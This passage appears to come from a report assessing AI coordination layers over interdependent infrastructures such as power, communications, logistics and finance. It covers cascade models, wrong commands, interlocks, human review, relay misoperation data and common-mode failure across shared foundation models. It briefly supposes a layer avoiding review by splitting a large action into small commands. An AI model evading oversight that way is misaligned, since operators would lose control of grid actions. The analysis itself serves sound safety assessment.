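Brummitt and colleagues built two random networks of 2,000 nodes, in which every node had three links within its own network. Each node also had one link to the other network with probability p. (In earlier sections, p was the share of nodes that survive the initial damage.) They dropped two million grains on random nodes, one at a time, and recorded the cascade that followed each. A grain had a 1% chance of disappearing whenever it moved, which kept the networks from filling up.

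A cascade counted as large if it toppled at least half of a network. As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance of a large cascade in one network fell by about 70%, then rose again at higher p. Over the same range, large cascades that began in the network itself became 80% rarer, while those arriving from the neighbouring network became steadily more common.

The best value of p depends on which cascades an operator wants to avoid:

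| Cascades to avoid | Best p |
|---|---|
| Small ones in one network (up to 51 topplings) | 0 |
| Medium ones in one network (100 to 150) | 0 or 1, with the worst value near 0.05 |
| Large ones in one network (400 or more) | About 0.075 |
| The largest across both networks together | 0 |

An operator whose bonus depends on the number of outages would therefore reject the links that protect best against a disaster.

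The effect in the last row arises because a new link raises the limit of the node at each end by one grain, so the two networks hold more load in total. To isolate this effect, Brummitt and colleagues ran a version in which cross-links replaced existing links instead of adding to them, using networks of 1,000 nodes. When they added links to raise p from 0.005 to 0.1, the largest cascades grew by about 205 topplings on average, close to the 190 grains of extra capacity. When they replaced links, the difference was 1.4 topplings, which is within the noise. Moving load may thus do little harm to the system as a whole if operators don't respond to the new connection by running more load through it, but in practice they often build connections to serve more demand.

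*Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* also reports that coupling made it more common for a single cascade to be large in both networks, which is a separate risk from total cascade size. This matters to a region whose hospitals can cope with losing either power or phones, but not both at once.

### Why some coupling helps, and why neighbours disagree

The branching averages explain the initial fall. An arriving grain topples a node with k links only if the node already holds k − 1 grains. Brummitt and colleagues assume that the node is equally likely to hold any number of grains from 0 to k − 1, so the grain topples it with probability 1/k. In an isolated network where every node has z links, a toppling node sends out z grains, and each topples its target with probability 1/z. One toppling therefore causes one more on average, so m is 1.

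A cross-link gives a node room for one more grain and sends some of its load elsewhere. One toppling then causes on average

1 − p/(z + 1) topplings in the same network, and

p/(z′ + 1) topplings in the other network,

where z′ is the number of links per node in the other network. With three links per node on both sides and p = 0.075, these averages are 0.981 and 0.019. If none of the load came back, a cascade would average about 53 topplings in the network where it began (1/0.01875), whereas at m = 1 only the size of the network and the lost grains would limit it.

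For equally connected networks, the two averages add up to 1 for every value of p, so the links between them move topplings without preventing any. The averages therefore can't be used to find the best p, which had to be found by simulation. Above that value, more of the diverted load returns, and the added capacity leads to larger cascades.

Brummitt and colleagues also tested networks that match the example region, with 1,000 nodes and four links per node. The best p was about 0.2, or 200 nodes with a cross-link. (This is not comparable with the region's q of 0.6, which counts nodes that take instructions from the layer, even if they exchange no load with anything.) The reduction in the region should be much smaller than 70%, because a sandpile fills up until m is close to 1, while the region's m is 0.7. At p = 0.2, the links divert 4% of the propagation. If they diverted the same share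 in the region, m within one infrastructure would fall to 0.67, and the share of its own disturbances that reach 20 nodes would fall from 1.9% to 1.4% (illustrative). That is a reduction of about a quarter, before adding the cascades that arrive from the neighbour.

Coupled networks with different capacities have the fewest large cascades at different levels of coupling. Suppose nodes in network A have three links and nodes in network B have four. A toppling in A causes p/5 topplings in B on average, where p is the level of coupling, but a toppling in B causes p/4 in A. The cascades that B causes in A are therefore 25% larger on average than those that A causes in B. In simulations, A had the fewest large cascades at a p of about 0.05 and B at about 0.3. Anyone proposing a level of coupling should therefore state which network's large failures it is meant to reduce. The operators of each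 network could also try to protect it by building more capacity than its neighbour has, which Brummitt and colleagues compare to an arms race.

Unequal load has a similar effect. In simulations of the two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 16 links between them, the researchers dropped grains more often on one grid than on the other. When nodes in the first grid received about 15 times as many grains as nodes in the second, the largest cascades that the first grid sent into the second were as large as the largest that the second produced by itself. The actual ratio for this pair is about 0.7, but some other pairs of connected grids in the area have ratios above 15.

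The climb at high p is less general than the initial fall. *Cascading failures in scale-free interdependent networks* (Turalska, Burghardt and colleagues, 2019) repeats the experiment on networks with a few highly connected hubs. In the basic version, the chance of a large cascade in one network fell as p rose to about 0.3, then stayed roughly level. It climbed again when nodes mostly had neighbours with similar numbers of links and the cross-links were random, but not when the cross-links joined hubs to hubs. So which nodes are linked can matter as much as how many. The paper also reports that nodes are closer to capacity than the 1/k rule implies, although the rule becomes more accurate as a large cascade progresses.

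The way operators run their networks can also create conflicts. Turalska and Swami (2020), in *Greedy control of cascading failures in interdependent networks*, gave each of two coupled sandpiles its own controller, which chose how often to set off a cascade. Avoiding cascades lets load build up until a huge one occurs, while triggering them often produces many small ones. When the two approaches were coupled, the network that avoided cascades benefited by shedding its excess load into the other, which was left worse off. Turalska and Swami conclude that operators should design such controls jointly, which is one of the better theoretical arguments for a shared layer. However, the result depends on how they calculate losses from failures. Under a second formula, a network did best with a partner that set off fewer cascades than it did.

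### When failed lines stay out of service

Zhuang, Arenas and Yağan (2017), in *Cascading failures in interdependent systems under a flow redistribution model*, analysed two networks, A and B, that carry load and whose failed lines do not recover. When a line in A fails, a share a of its load moves to B, and the surviving lines in A divide the rest equally. Load from a failed line in B is redistributed in the same way, with a share b moving to A. A line fails when the extra load exceeds its spare capacity.

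For example, suppose A and B each have 1,000 lines that carry 10 units and can take one more (illustrative):

| Lines lost in A | No load moves (a = 0) | Half the failed load moves (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | A collapses, B is unaffected | Both survive |
| 200 | A collapses, B is unaffected | Both collapse |

If 100 lines in A fail, the other 900 have to take 1,000 units, or 1.11 each, which is too much. If B takes half of that load, A's surviving lines take 0.56 each and B's lines take 0.5 each. If 200 lines fail, A's half of the load comes to 1.25 units for each surviving line, so all of A fails, and its load then brings down B.

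Zhuang and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with varied loads. Coupling widened the range of initial damage that both networks survived and the range that destroyed both, leaving fewer cases in which only one survived. For two identical networks with 60% spare capacity on every line, the best share of load to move was about 0.53 in each direction. At a share of about 0.37, A started losing many extra lines when the initial damage reached 2.7%, B was unaffected until 2.9%, and both collapsed at 3.1%. An operator of B would have seen no trouble at 2.8%, only 0.3 percentage points below the level at which both networks collapsed.

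In this model, many combinations of a and b came close to the best result, so the partners could choose a level of coupling that both consider fair. But the measure was the damage needed to bring down either network, which already assumes that the partners share an interest in protecting both.

A different model better fits a shared layer that mainly sends instructions. In *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang and Yağan (2018) coupled a physical network that carries load to a control network that doesn't. A control node works as long as it belongs to the giant component, and each physical node fails if its control node does. No load passes between the networks, so neither can relieve the other, and the system always collapses abruptly once the initial damage is large enough. That threshold depends on the spare capacity. With a random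 control network, Zhang and Yağan found that giving every physical node the same spare capacity worked better than giving busier nodes more.

The argument for an optimal level of coupling therefore applies only to links that carry load. A proposed shared layer would usually also add links that only spread failure, so an assessor has to count the two kinds separately.

### What load can move between sectors

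A grain that leaves one sandpile is the same grain when it arrives in the next. For real infrastructures, this means that the receiving side must be able to do the same job and must have room for it. Two power grids meet the first condition easily. Two transport systems often do as well, since passengers can switch from a metro to a bus, but the second condition may fail. Zhuang and colleagues cite a storm in Beijing in 2012 that closed a metro line, after which 100 bus routes took detours, skipped stops or shut down. (Some of that was probably due to the rain itself.)

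A data centre that moves its work to another site is the closest match to a sandpile's cross-link that also involves AI. *Flexibility from Networks of Data Centers* (2019) calls the path between sites a virtual link and measures it by the electricity demand that moves with the work. *Remunerating Space-Time, Load-Shifting Flexibility from Data Centers in Electricity Markets* (2021) notes that virtual links do not obey the laws of power flow. It also limits the work each site may receive to what its computers can handle, whereas the sandpile's links have no such limit. A coordination layer that checked for room before each transfer might avoid some of the harm from high coupling, though the sandpile studies do not test this.

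Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, report a field test of such a transfer. They limited the power of an 80-GPU cluster in Virginia for three hours, and software sent some of its requests to an identical cluster in Chicago, whose demand rose by 3.1 kilowatts. Users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for a response to begin, and delays in Chicago spiked briefly until more GPUs came online. The test was small and used requests from a benchmarking tool, and most of the team works for the company that makes the control software. It still shows that software can move load between sites in this way, and that the move can briefly strain the receiving site.

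Methods for moving work to a later time are more developed. In London, Williams and colleagues cut the demand of a 130-kilowatt cluster by about 30% within 40 seconds, fast enough to help in many cascades. An earlier trial in Phoenix, described in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025), reduced a cluster's demand by 25% for three hours. Google now has contracts with US utilities that let it limit or shift a total of one gigawatt of demand (Terrell, *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, 2026). The company built the underlying platform in 2020 to run computing tasks where renewable power was plentiful, according to E&E News' *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster*.

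In Chen and Zheng's simulations (*To Defer or To Shift?*, 2026), flexible data centres lowered grid costs by 3% to 21%, but delaying work by more than three hours brought almost no further benefit. In one congested network, the cheapest plan required 7.1% more spending on new generating capacity but lowered the total cost by 3.5%.

Several simulations coordinate power with another sector:

| Sectors | What moves | Effect of coordination |
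|---|---|---|
| Gas and power | Generation, planned around limits in the gas network | At most 0.52% of electric load cut and no gas load, against up to 5% and over 15% |
| Electricity, water and gas | Electricity use by the water and gas systems, to off-peak hours | Electricity costs down 12.7% for water and 15.7% for gas |
| Transport and power | Vehicle charging, from morning and evening to midday | Generator costs down 28%, with no change in travel costs |

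The gas and power result, from *Stochastic Hybrid Approximation for Uncertainty Management in Gas-Electric Systems* (2021), is the most relevant to reliability because it measures lost service. It comes from a case that made gas generation artificially cheap to emphasise the link between the two networks, so the usual benefit is probably smaller. The other two studies measure costs, and lower costs do not necessarily mean fewer cascades. In *The joint optimization of critical interdependent infrastructure of an electricity-water-gas system* (2018), the gas network's operating and maintenance costs rose by 12.4%, though its savings on electricity were larger. In *Optimal Multi-Modal Transportation and Electric Power Flow* (2025), the source of the charging result, travel costs stay the same because only the charging times change.

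In most of these examples, one sector changes the time at which it uses another's service. When the water system delays its pumps, it helps the grid but doesn't take over any of the grid's work. The delay is closer to a cut in demand than to a second sandpile absorbing the overflow, so the best values of p do not apply.

For the example region, the possible transfers look like this:

| Pair | What could move | Evidence |
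|---|---|---|
| Power and communications | Computing work, to another hour or another region's grid | Field tests |
| Power and logistics | Charging of electric trucks, to another hour | Simulation |
| Finance and communications | Non-urgent payments, to a quieter hour | No known measurement |
| Power and finance | Almost nothing | Not applicable |
| Logistics and finance | Nothing | Not applicable |
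| Logistics and communications | Nothing | Not applicable |

A bank cannot carry current for an overloaded power line, and a phone network cannot deliver a container. For the last three pairs, an assessor should therefore count no benefit from load sharing, however well the layer coordinates them. Within logistics, a container can switch from rail to road if trucks and drivers are available, but there seems to be no published measurement of how much a cross-sector coordinator would add to what freight companies already do.

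Where load can move, the estimate may already include the benefit. Suppose an assessor has lowered the grid's m from 0.7 to 0.65 because the layer relieves overloads. If the simulation behind the lower figure included flexible data centres, counting the transfers again would exaggerate the benefit. The assessor also should not credit a shared layer with transfers that companies and utilities could arrange by contract. Google's gigawatt comes from its contracts with individual utilities, with no AI system in charge of both sides.

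## Separating loss of control from wrong commands

The benefit estimates so far assume that the layer sends correct instructions. In most models of interdependent infrastructures, a failed controller stops sending instructions but never sends wrong ones. In the two-network model, a failed controller disappears and its partner fails with it. In the Polish grid experiment, the control centre can lose contact with a substation but never sends it a harmful instruction.

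Boyaci, Narimani and colleagues (2022) used more realistic physics in *Spatio-Temporal Failure Propagation in Cyber-Physical Power Systems*, but still assumed that a failed controller stops sending commands rather than sending wrong ones. They simulated random damage to grids of 30, 118 and 300 nodes using the full equations for alternating current, because simplified equations tend to leave too many components in service. Each grid node has a partner in a communications network, and if one fails, so does the other.

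In this model, including the communications network can make failures spread faster. That follows almost directly from the rule, because the network doesn't relieve any overloads. The result doesn't apply to a coordination layer that has a working fallback, or to one that keeps working but sends wrong commands.

### Three states for a controlled node

To include wrong commands, a model needs three states for each node that the layer serves:

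- **Correctly controlled:** the node receives and carries out suitable instructions.
- **Uncontrolled:** no instructions arrive, and the equipment keeps its last setting or a local default.
- **Wrongly commanded:** the node carries out an instruction that causes or worsens a failure.

Suppose three parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 units, carry 80 each to a town that uses 240 (illustrative):

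| State | First event | Load on each line still in service | Town receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly controlled | A line trips | 120, then 100 after the layer sheds 40 units | 200 |
| Uncontrolled | A line trips | 120, so both trip | 0 |
| Uncontrolled | None | 80 | 240 |
| Wrongly commanded | The layer opens a line | 120, so both trip | 0 |

Loss of control does no harm in this example until a line trips, whereas a wrong command starts the collapse without any earlier fault.

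The layer could in principle relieve the overload by shedding 40 units after opening the line. But the mistake that led it to open the line may also keep it from detecting the overload. Suppose the layer is using a reading from the night, when the town used 120 units. It opens a line to keep the voltage down and calculates that the other two will carry 60 units each, so it sheds nothing.

Grid operators normally keep a margin against such events by following the N−1 rule, which requires that losing any one component overloads nothing else. The town could then use at most 200 units, because opening one line would leave the other two carrying exactly 100 each. A supplier may propose relaxing the rule because the layer can shed load so quickly, which would let the lines carry 240. The extra 40 units are safe only while the layer works correctly, so an assessor who counts them as a benefit should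 also count the lost margin as a drawback. Even the full margin protects against the loss of only one line, and a layer can open two with one command.

A fallback doesn't help much against wrong commands, because equipment usually switches to it only when instructions stop arriving. In one case of the branching calculation for the example region, a failure in the layer caused an average of b = 0.06 failures in each infrastructure, because 60% of servers each supported a node and the fallback failed one time in ten. As an illustration, if one server fault in five produces wrong commands instead of silence, and the fallback never catches them, b becomes 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2), or about 0.17. The faults that produce wrong commands would then cause more than two thirds of the failures.

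### How often each state does harm

Suppose the region's grid has 10 disturbances a year and the layer is unavailable 0.1% of the time. If the two are unrelated, they coincide 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century. Now suppose the layer sends one command a minute, which is 525,600 a year, and one in a million is harmful. That gives about 0.5 harmful commands a year, or one every two years. Wrong commands would be about 50 times as frequent as outages that coincide with a disturbance. For the two rates to be equal, only one command in 53 million could be harmful. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

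The figure of 0.01 is probably too low, because a storm that damages the grid may also cut the layer's data links. If the layer were unavailable in 5% of disturbances, this would happen 0.5 times a year, as often as a harmful command. But with a good fallback, the grid would lose only the layer's help, and the chance that a disturbance reaches 20 nodes would rise from 1.1% back to 1.9%.

The damage from a harmful command depends on how many nodes it puts out of service. With m = 0.7 and the Poisson assumption used earlier for the region, the results are (illustrative):

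| Nodes put out of service by one command | Chance of at least 20 failures in total | Large cascades a year, at 0.5 harmful commands a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 28% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 83% | 0.42 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.5 |

The grid already has 0.2 large cascades a year without the layer. Harmful commands that affect one node would hardly change that, because each is only one more small disturbance. If each command affected ten nodes, the total would triple. The region's limit of 50 nodes per instruction is therefore too high at this error rate, and a limit of five would prevent almost three quarters of these cascades.

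The table treats the affected nodes as typical, but some matter far more than others. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling and Identification of Worst-Case Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, searched two small test grids for the single line disturbance that does the most damage. In the 9-node grid, the worst disturbance left every customer without power, and in the 14-node grid, only a group of four nodes still worked at the end. Because the grids are so small and nobody in the simulation sheds load to stop the cascade, the results show what is possible rather than what is likely. A mistaken layer isn't looking for the worst line, but it probably sends most of its commands to the equipment with the most influence over the grid, so the average harm from a wrong command may be greater than in a model of random failures.

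### Interlocks and human review

An interlock is a separate check that blocks any instruction that would break a fixed limit. For the three lines, it could block a command to open one whenever the others would then carry more than 100 units. If an interlock stops 90% of harmful commands, the rate falls from 0.5 a year to 0.05. If a human reviewer then catches 80% of the rest, the rate falls to 0.01, the same as the first estimate for loss of control. These figures are illustrative.

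Multiplying the two percentages assumes that the reviewer does equally well on the commands the interlock lets through. Those commands probably look normal, so the reviewer may catch far fewer of them. If the reviewer caught 20%, the rate would be 0.04. If the interlock and the reviewer rely on the same wrong reading as the layer, neither may stop anything. An interlock should therefore have its own measurements.

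People also can't review every command at this pace. At one command a minute and ten minutes per review, ten people would have to be reviewing at all times. If only the largest 1% of commands needed approval, there would be about 14 a day, or two and a half hours of work for one person. Reviewing only the largest commands works well with a limit on command size, as long as the layer can't avoid review by splitting a large action into many small commands.

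When an interlock blocks a command, the node stays at its last setting, so a wrong command becomes a brief loss of control. That is usually an improvement, because most of the time there is no disturbance. But the interlock will also block some correct commands. If it blocked 1% of the layer's correct responses to disturbances, the grid would go without help 0.1 times a year, ten times the first estimate for outages of the layer (illustrative). An assessor should ask how often the interlock lets wrong commands through and how often it blocks correct ones.

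### What outage records show

There is no public count of wrong commands from AI layers, so the nearest evidence comes from older automation and human operators. *Spontaneous synchrony in power-grid networks* (Motter, Myers and colleagues, 2013) reports, based on disturbance reports from 1992 to 2009, that more than three quarters of large US outages involved equipment misoperation or human error, among other factors. These errors did not necessarily cause the outages, since a storm or an overload may have come first.

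Most of the recent data concern protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line when they detect a fault. In these records, "misoperation" is a broader term than "wrong command" is here. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) uses it for relays that fail to operate, operate too late or operate when they shouldn't. Disconnecting a healthy line resembles a wrong command, but doing nothing during a fault is closer to the uncontrolled state.

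Most relay misoperations are unnecessary trips. In its *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*, WECC, which oversees reliability on the western North American grid, also counts six cases in one quarter in which a relay tripped late or not at all during a fault. WECC rates these as more severe because the fault stays on the system until more distant equipment clears it. An assessor who uses relay data should therefore separate late and failed trips from unnecessary ones.

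The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, publishes the broadest figures. According to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), relays and related equipment operated 19,370 times in 2024, and 5.6% of those operations (1,085) were misoperations. Yet 57% of the year's reported transmission events (34 of 60) involved at least one misoperation, down from 66% in 2023.

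Misoperations may well turn small faults into serious events, but part of the gap between 5.6% and 57% could come from the number of operations in each event. If each operation has a 5.6% chance of going wrong, an event with 15 operations has a 58% chance of including at least one error, even if the error made no difference. To tell the two explanations apart, an assessor would need to know how many operations each event involved and what would have happened without the error.

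The relay data also provide a rough check on the estimate of 0.5 harmful commands a year. If the layer responded once to each of the grid's 10 disturbances and got 5.6% of the responses wrong, it would issue 0.56 harmful commands a year. The agreement is a coincidence, but it shows that a rate of one harmful command in a million is not obviously too pessimistic. Relays are tested mainly by faults, whereas most of a layer's commands are routine. A supplier should therefore report the error rate during disturbances separately, since thousands of easy commands could hide a poor record on the difficult ones.

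Error rates vary between places and over time. The rate for the western grid was 4.55% in 2024, its lowest in five years, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). In the northeast, the rate was 12%, by NERC's counts. NERC attributes the rise there partly to flooding and partly to equipment that misoperated repeatedly before its owners fixed it. In Texas, the rate rose from 4.6% in 2024 to 6.0% in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). The repeated errors in the northeast are a reason not to treat wrong commands as independent events, since a layer that has made a mistake may repeat it until someone finds the cause.

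NERC links 43% of misoperations to human performance, including 26% to incorrect settings. On the western grid, misoperations from incorrect settings rose by 60% in 2024, to 88, even though the overall misoperation rate fell. All the western misoperations that came from errors in settings, logic or design involved digital relays, probably because these relays are now so common, according to WECC. It suggests that unfamiliar ways of configuring new relays and the loss of experienced staff may have contributed to the rise in incorrect settings. It recommends peer review, standard checks of settings and checklists for new equipment.

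A wrong relay setting can go unnoticed for months because it does harm only when a fault requires the relay to act. If a layer both switches equipment and adjusts settings, some nodes that look correctly controlled will have settings that make them fail during a later fault. As an illustration, suppose 2% of nodes have a wrong setting and each disturbance depends on the settings of three nodes. With 10 disturbances a year, a wrong setting would be used an average of 0.6 times a year. An interlock that checks only the immediate effect of a command would miss these errors, since changing a setting has no immediate effect.

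### Stale data and advice under time pressure

A command that fits the layer's data can still be wrong for the grid if the data is out of date. The example of the three lines shows how to set an age limit for data. Opening one line is safe as long as the town uses no more than 200 units. If the last reading was 120 units and demand can rise by up to 2 units a minute, the layer can rely on that reading for 40 minutes. After that, it should get a new reading or leave the line closed. The limit depends on the decision, so a single age limit for all data would be too strict for some commands and too loose for others.

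Extending a model to cover more networks can bring in more bad data. Grid control rooms use software to estimate the current state of the grid and to test what would happen if a component failed. NERC counted ten events in 2024 in which operators lost these functions, up from six in 2023, and the main contributor was the modelling of neighbouring networks. Many operators had extended their models beyond their own territory, which increased the risk of inaccurate readings and errors in the modelled network layout. A layer over four infrastructures would have to extend its model much further. The operators in NERC's cases knew they had lost the software, but a layer that kept running with the wrong layout could send wrong commands without anyone noticing.

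Human approval is weakest when there is little time. In the hypothetical case from Thapa and colleagues, an engineer short of time accepted an unsafe switching action. They attribute such mistakes partly to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The bias is older than AI, but they argue that the persuasive output of general-purpose models makes it harder to know when to trust the machine.

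Even a careful engineer can approve a wrong command. Suppose an overloaded line will trip in two minutes, checking the advice takes five, and the advice is right 99 times in 100. Accepting it unchecked is then sensible, but it means the engineer also accepts the advice the one time in 100 that it is wrong. A test of reviewers in calm conditions would therefore overestimate how many wrong commands they stop in a crisis.

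One remedy, which Thapa and colleagues want, is to give operators explanations that help them decide whether to trust a recommendation, override it or switch to a fallback. The explanation should give the uncertainty, the source of the data, any limits the action would break and the available fallbacks.

Another option is to require approval based on how much harm a mistake would do. In the example, shedding 40 units unnecessarily leaves the town with 200, while opening a line wrongly leaves it with none. The layer could shed small amounts of load immediately but need approval to open a line or reconnect load. This would not suit every infrastructure, since for a hospital even a short power cut could be the more dangerous mistake.

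### Why availability figures miss wrong commands

Suppliers often quote availability, the share of time that a system is working. This measures only loss of control, so a layer that answers every request has an availability of 100% even if it sends a harmful command every day.

The control-room systems that monitor and operate North American grids were available 99.992% of the time from 2020 to 2024, according to NERC. Of the 42 events involving these systems reported in 2024, 27 included a complete loss of monitoring or control, but none of the 42 caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. This is good evidence that grids can usually withstand a loss of central control, at least while staff and local equipment can manage without it. However, the availability figure doesn't measure whether relays operated correctly.

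Availability is also an incomplete measure of loss of control because it leaves out how long each outage lasts. An unavailability of 0.1% could mean about 105 five-minute outages a year or a single outage of almost nine hours. The example region's grid can run for 30 minutes without the layer, so it would keep running through the short outages but not the long one. The control-room outages in NERC's records lasted 77 minutes on average.

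To estimate the rate of wrong commands, an assessor needs a log of the layer's commands, the data it had when it issued them and what happened next. Even a complete log can leave some errors unexplained. On the western grid, where engineers review every reported misoperation, 6% of the 2024 cases still had no known cause.

A trial is unlikely to settle the question. If a system makes no harmful error in N independent commands, its true error rate is, by the usual statistical rule, below 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million commands without a harmful one, or nearly six years at one a minute. Showing that wrong commands are no more frequent than the 0.01 a year estimated for loss of control would take a 300-year trial without a harmful command. Simulation can produce commands much faster, but only for situations its designers thought to include.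 A supplier who claims such a low rate after a one-year trial is relying mostly on the interlocks, so the assessor should test those directly by feeding them harmful commands in a simulator and counting how many get through.

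## Adding common-mode failure

A flaw in an AI model can cause wrong commands in several infrastructures at once. In the earlier example of four companies with four AI suppliers, the grid operator, the freight company and the phone company turned out to use the same base model. If an update makes that model misread old sensor data, all three could issue harmful instructions on the same morning, even though no failure has spread from the grid to the depots or the phone masts.

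Cutting the links between infrastructures keeps cascades from spreading between them, but it doesn't prevent a common-mode failure like this one. In the branching calculation, cutting every link through the layer reduces ab to zero, but a shared flaw increases the number of initial failures. Suppose the flaw puts ten nodes out of service in each of the region's four infrastructures. With m = 0.7 and no links, those 40 failures grow to an average of 40/(1 − 0.7), or about 133 (illustrative).

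Failures at the same time don't prove that there was a cascade. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, point out that a hidden common cause and contagion look alike in aggregate data. Failures that happen one after another don't prove a cascade either, because a common cause can also produce a sequence, as when a storm brings down several power lines in turn.

A better test is to examine companies that either shared a model with the failed companies or were linked to them, but not both. If an unlinked company with the shared model also failed, the model is the likelier cause. If a linked company with a different model failed, and unlinked companies with the shared model didn't, the failure probably spread through the links.

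### The beta-factor method

Engineers most often describe common-mode failure with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a unit's failures that come from events striking every unit at once. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. If each of n units fails with probability Q, then

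probability that all n fail ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

The first term is the shared event and the second is a coincidence of separate failures. With Q = 0.01, the results are (illustrative):

| Number of systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

A β of 5% makes the loss of all four systems 50,000 times as likely. It also removes almost all the benefit of adding a third and fourth system, because the shared event strikes them too. Assuming independence would be roughly right for four systems only if β were well below one in a million.

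In the region, wrong commands reached the grid 0.5 times a year in the earlier estimate. Suppose the other three infrastructures have the same rate. If the errors were independent, all four would receive a harmful command in the same week about once in two million years. With β = 0.05, all four receive one at the same moment 0.025 times a year, or once every 40 years. If each command put ten nodes out of service, nearly half of these events would start a large cascade in all four infrastructures. The total number of harmful commands is the same in both cases. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

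The method is crude because it assumes that a shared event either hits every unit or doesn't happen. In the four-company example, a flaw in the common base model would affect three companies but not the bank. The alpha-factor model, which *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes, allows for this by giving separate probabilities to failures that involve exactly one, two, three or four units. But it needs more data, and although engineers usually know a lot about how often a single component fails, they have very little information on how often several fail from one cause.

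A simpler remedy is to give each group of units that share a part its own β, as *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) does for digital control systems in nuclear plants. Suppose that Q = 0.01, that the login service all four companies use causes 1% of each one's failures, and that the base model causes another 4% at the three companies that use it. All four then fail together with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and the three fail together with a probability of about 5 in 10,000, counting both causes. An assessor can take the groups from the dependency record, which already lists the shared parts.

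The values of β are harder to get. In the nuclear study, engineers use a checklist to score how similar the units are and how well the design protects against shared causes, then weight the scores by importance and combine them into one number. So even for nuclear plants, β can depend partly on expert judgement. There seems to be no established value for AI models. Operators have no public record of AI failures from which to count the shared ones, and each new version of a model may fail in different ways. The 5% used here is therefore a placeholder, and an assessor should try several values.

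### Fleets that share a foundation model

Nagaraj and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve system writing in their own names, study what happens as more AI agents run on one foundation model. In their model, each agent's loss combines a random loss of its own, which averages μ, with a shared shock of size M, which hits every agent at once with probability p. A bad model update could cause such a shock.

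They measure risk by the expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. As the fleet grows, individual bad luck averages out and the expected shortfall per agent approaches

Mp/0.05 + μ

In the paper's example, each agent's average loss is μ = 0.15 before a shared shock, which has probability p = 0.03 and adds a loss of M = 1 per agent. The shock occurs in 3% of all cases, which is three fifths of the worst 5%, so it adds 0.6 to the average loss in those worst cases. An operator therefore can't bring the expected shortfall below 0.75 per agent by adding more agents of the same kind, even though the average loss across all cases is only 0.18. Without the shared shock, the expected shortfall would fall toward 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

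The model treats contagion separately. If each agent has links to c others on average, and a compromise crosses each link with probability q (not the coupling fraction here), an outbreak stays small when cq is below one. This is the same kind of threshold as the growth factor of one in the branching calculation. At cq = 2, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the fleet. Splitting the fleet into 16 isolated blocks limits a single outbreak to about 5% of the fleet, but an attacker who can start one in every block still reaches about 80%.

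Nagaraj and Lee claim that monitoring can't remove the floor. In another example, they calculate a floor of 0.304 for irreversible harm, and stronger detection doesn't change it. Halving the share of agents exposed to the shock lowers the floor to 0.157, and so does a preventive measure that halves the extra harm the shock causes.

This follows almost directly from the assumption that detection acts only after the irreversible action is complete. That assumption fits some actions in the region, such as a switching command that destroys a transformer, but operators can reverse others by reconnecting load or releasing a blocked payment. Monitoring also helps if the shock doesn't strike every node at once. If operators install each model update on 5% of nodes and wait a day before continuing, monitoring can catch a flaw while the other 95% still run the old version. Nagaraj and Lee count such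 staged updates as a way to reduce exposure, but staging achieves little unless somebody is watching the first group. An interlock would probably count as prevention in their terms.

Nagaraj and Lee stress that their parameters are illustrative, and the floor depends heavily on them. If p were 0.003 instead of 0.03, the first floor would fall from 0.75 to 0.21. They say p and similar quantities are the hardest to estimate, since a fleet may have had only one such event, or none. The exact contagion threshold also assumes that links form at random. The conclusion that a shared shock doesn't average out is more reliable, because it holds for any p above zero.

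They also show that a floor can exist without a shared model. If agents copy each other more under stress, their losses rise together even when every agent runs on a different model. In their example, this raises the expected shortfall to 0.29, compared with an average loss of 0.17. No experiment has yet tested whether AI agents copy each other more under stress.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

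Buying from a second vendor reduces β only to the extent that the two vendors' models fail on different occasions. Models that share no components can still fail together because some situations are hard for every model. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of situations are hard, and that each model fails in 20% of those and in none of the rest. Each model then fails 1% of the time. Even if the models fail independently within the hard situations, two fail together with probability 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.2%, which is 20 times as often as if their failures were fully independent. By the same comparison, four fail together 8,000 times as often.

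Models from different vendors also have much in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI systems can share, including training data, an ancestor model, the training procedure, and the tools and prompts around the model. Switching vendors mostly changes the training procedure, but the training data usually still overlap.

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. A typical increase in one model's accuracy had a larger effect, adding over 5 points. Using leading models from two different companies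 may therefore give less protection against common-mode failure than expected.

More recent studies mostly agree, though the size of the overlap varies widely:

- When leading models judged which of two answers was better, errors by models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). Pairs of a leading model and an open-weight one had only 0.07, but the open-weight models were less accurate.
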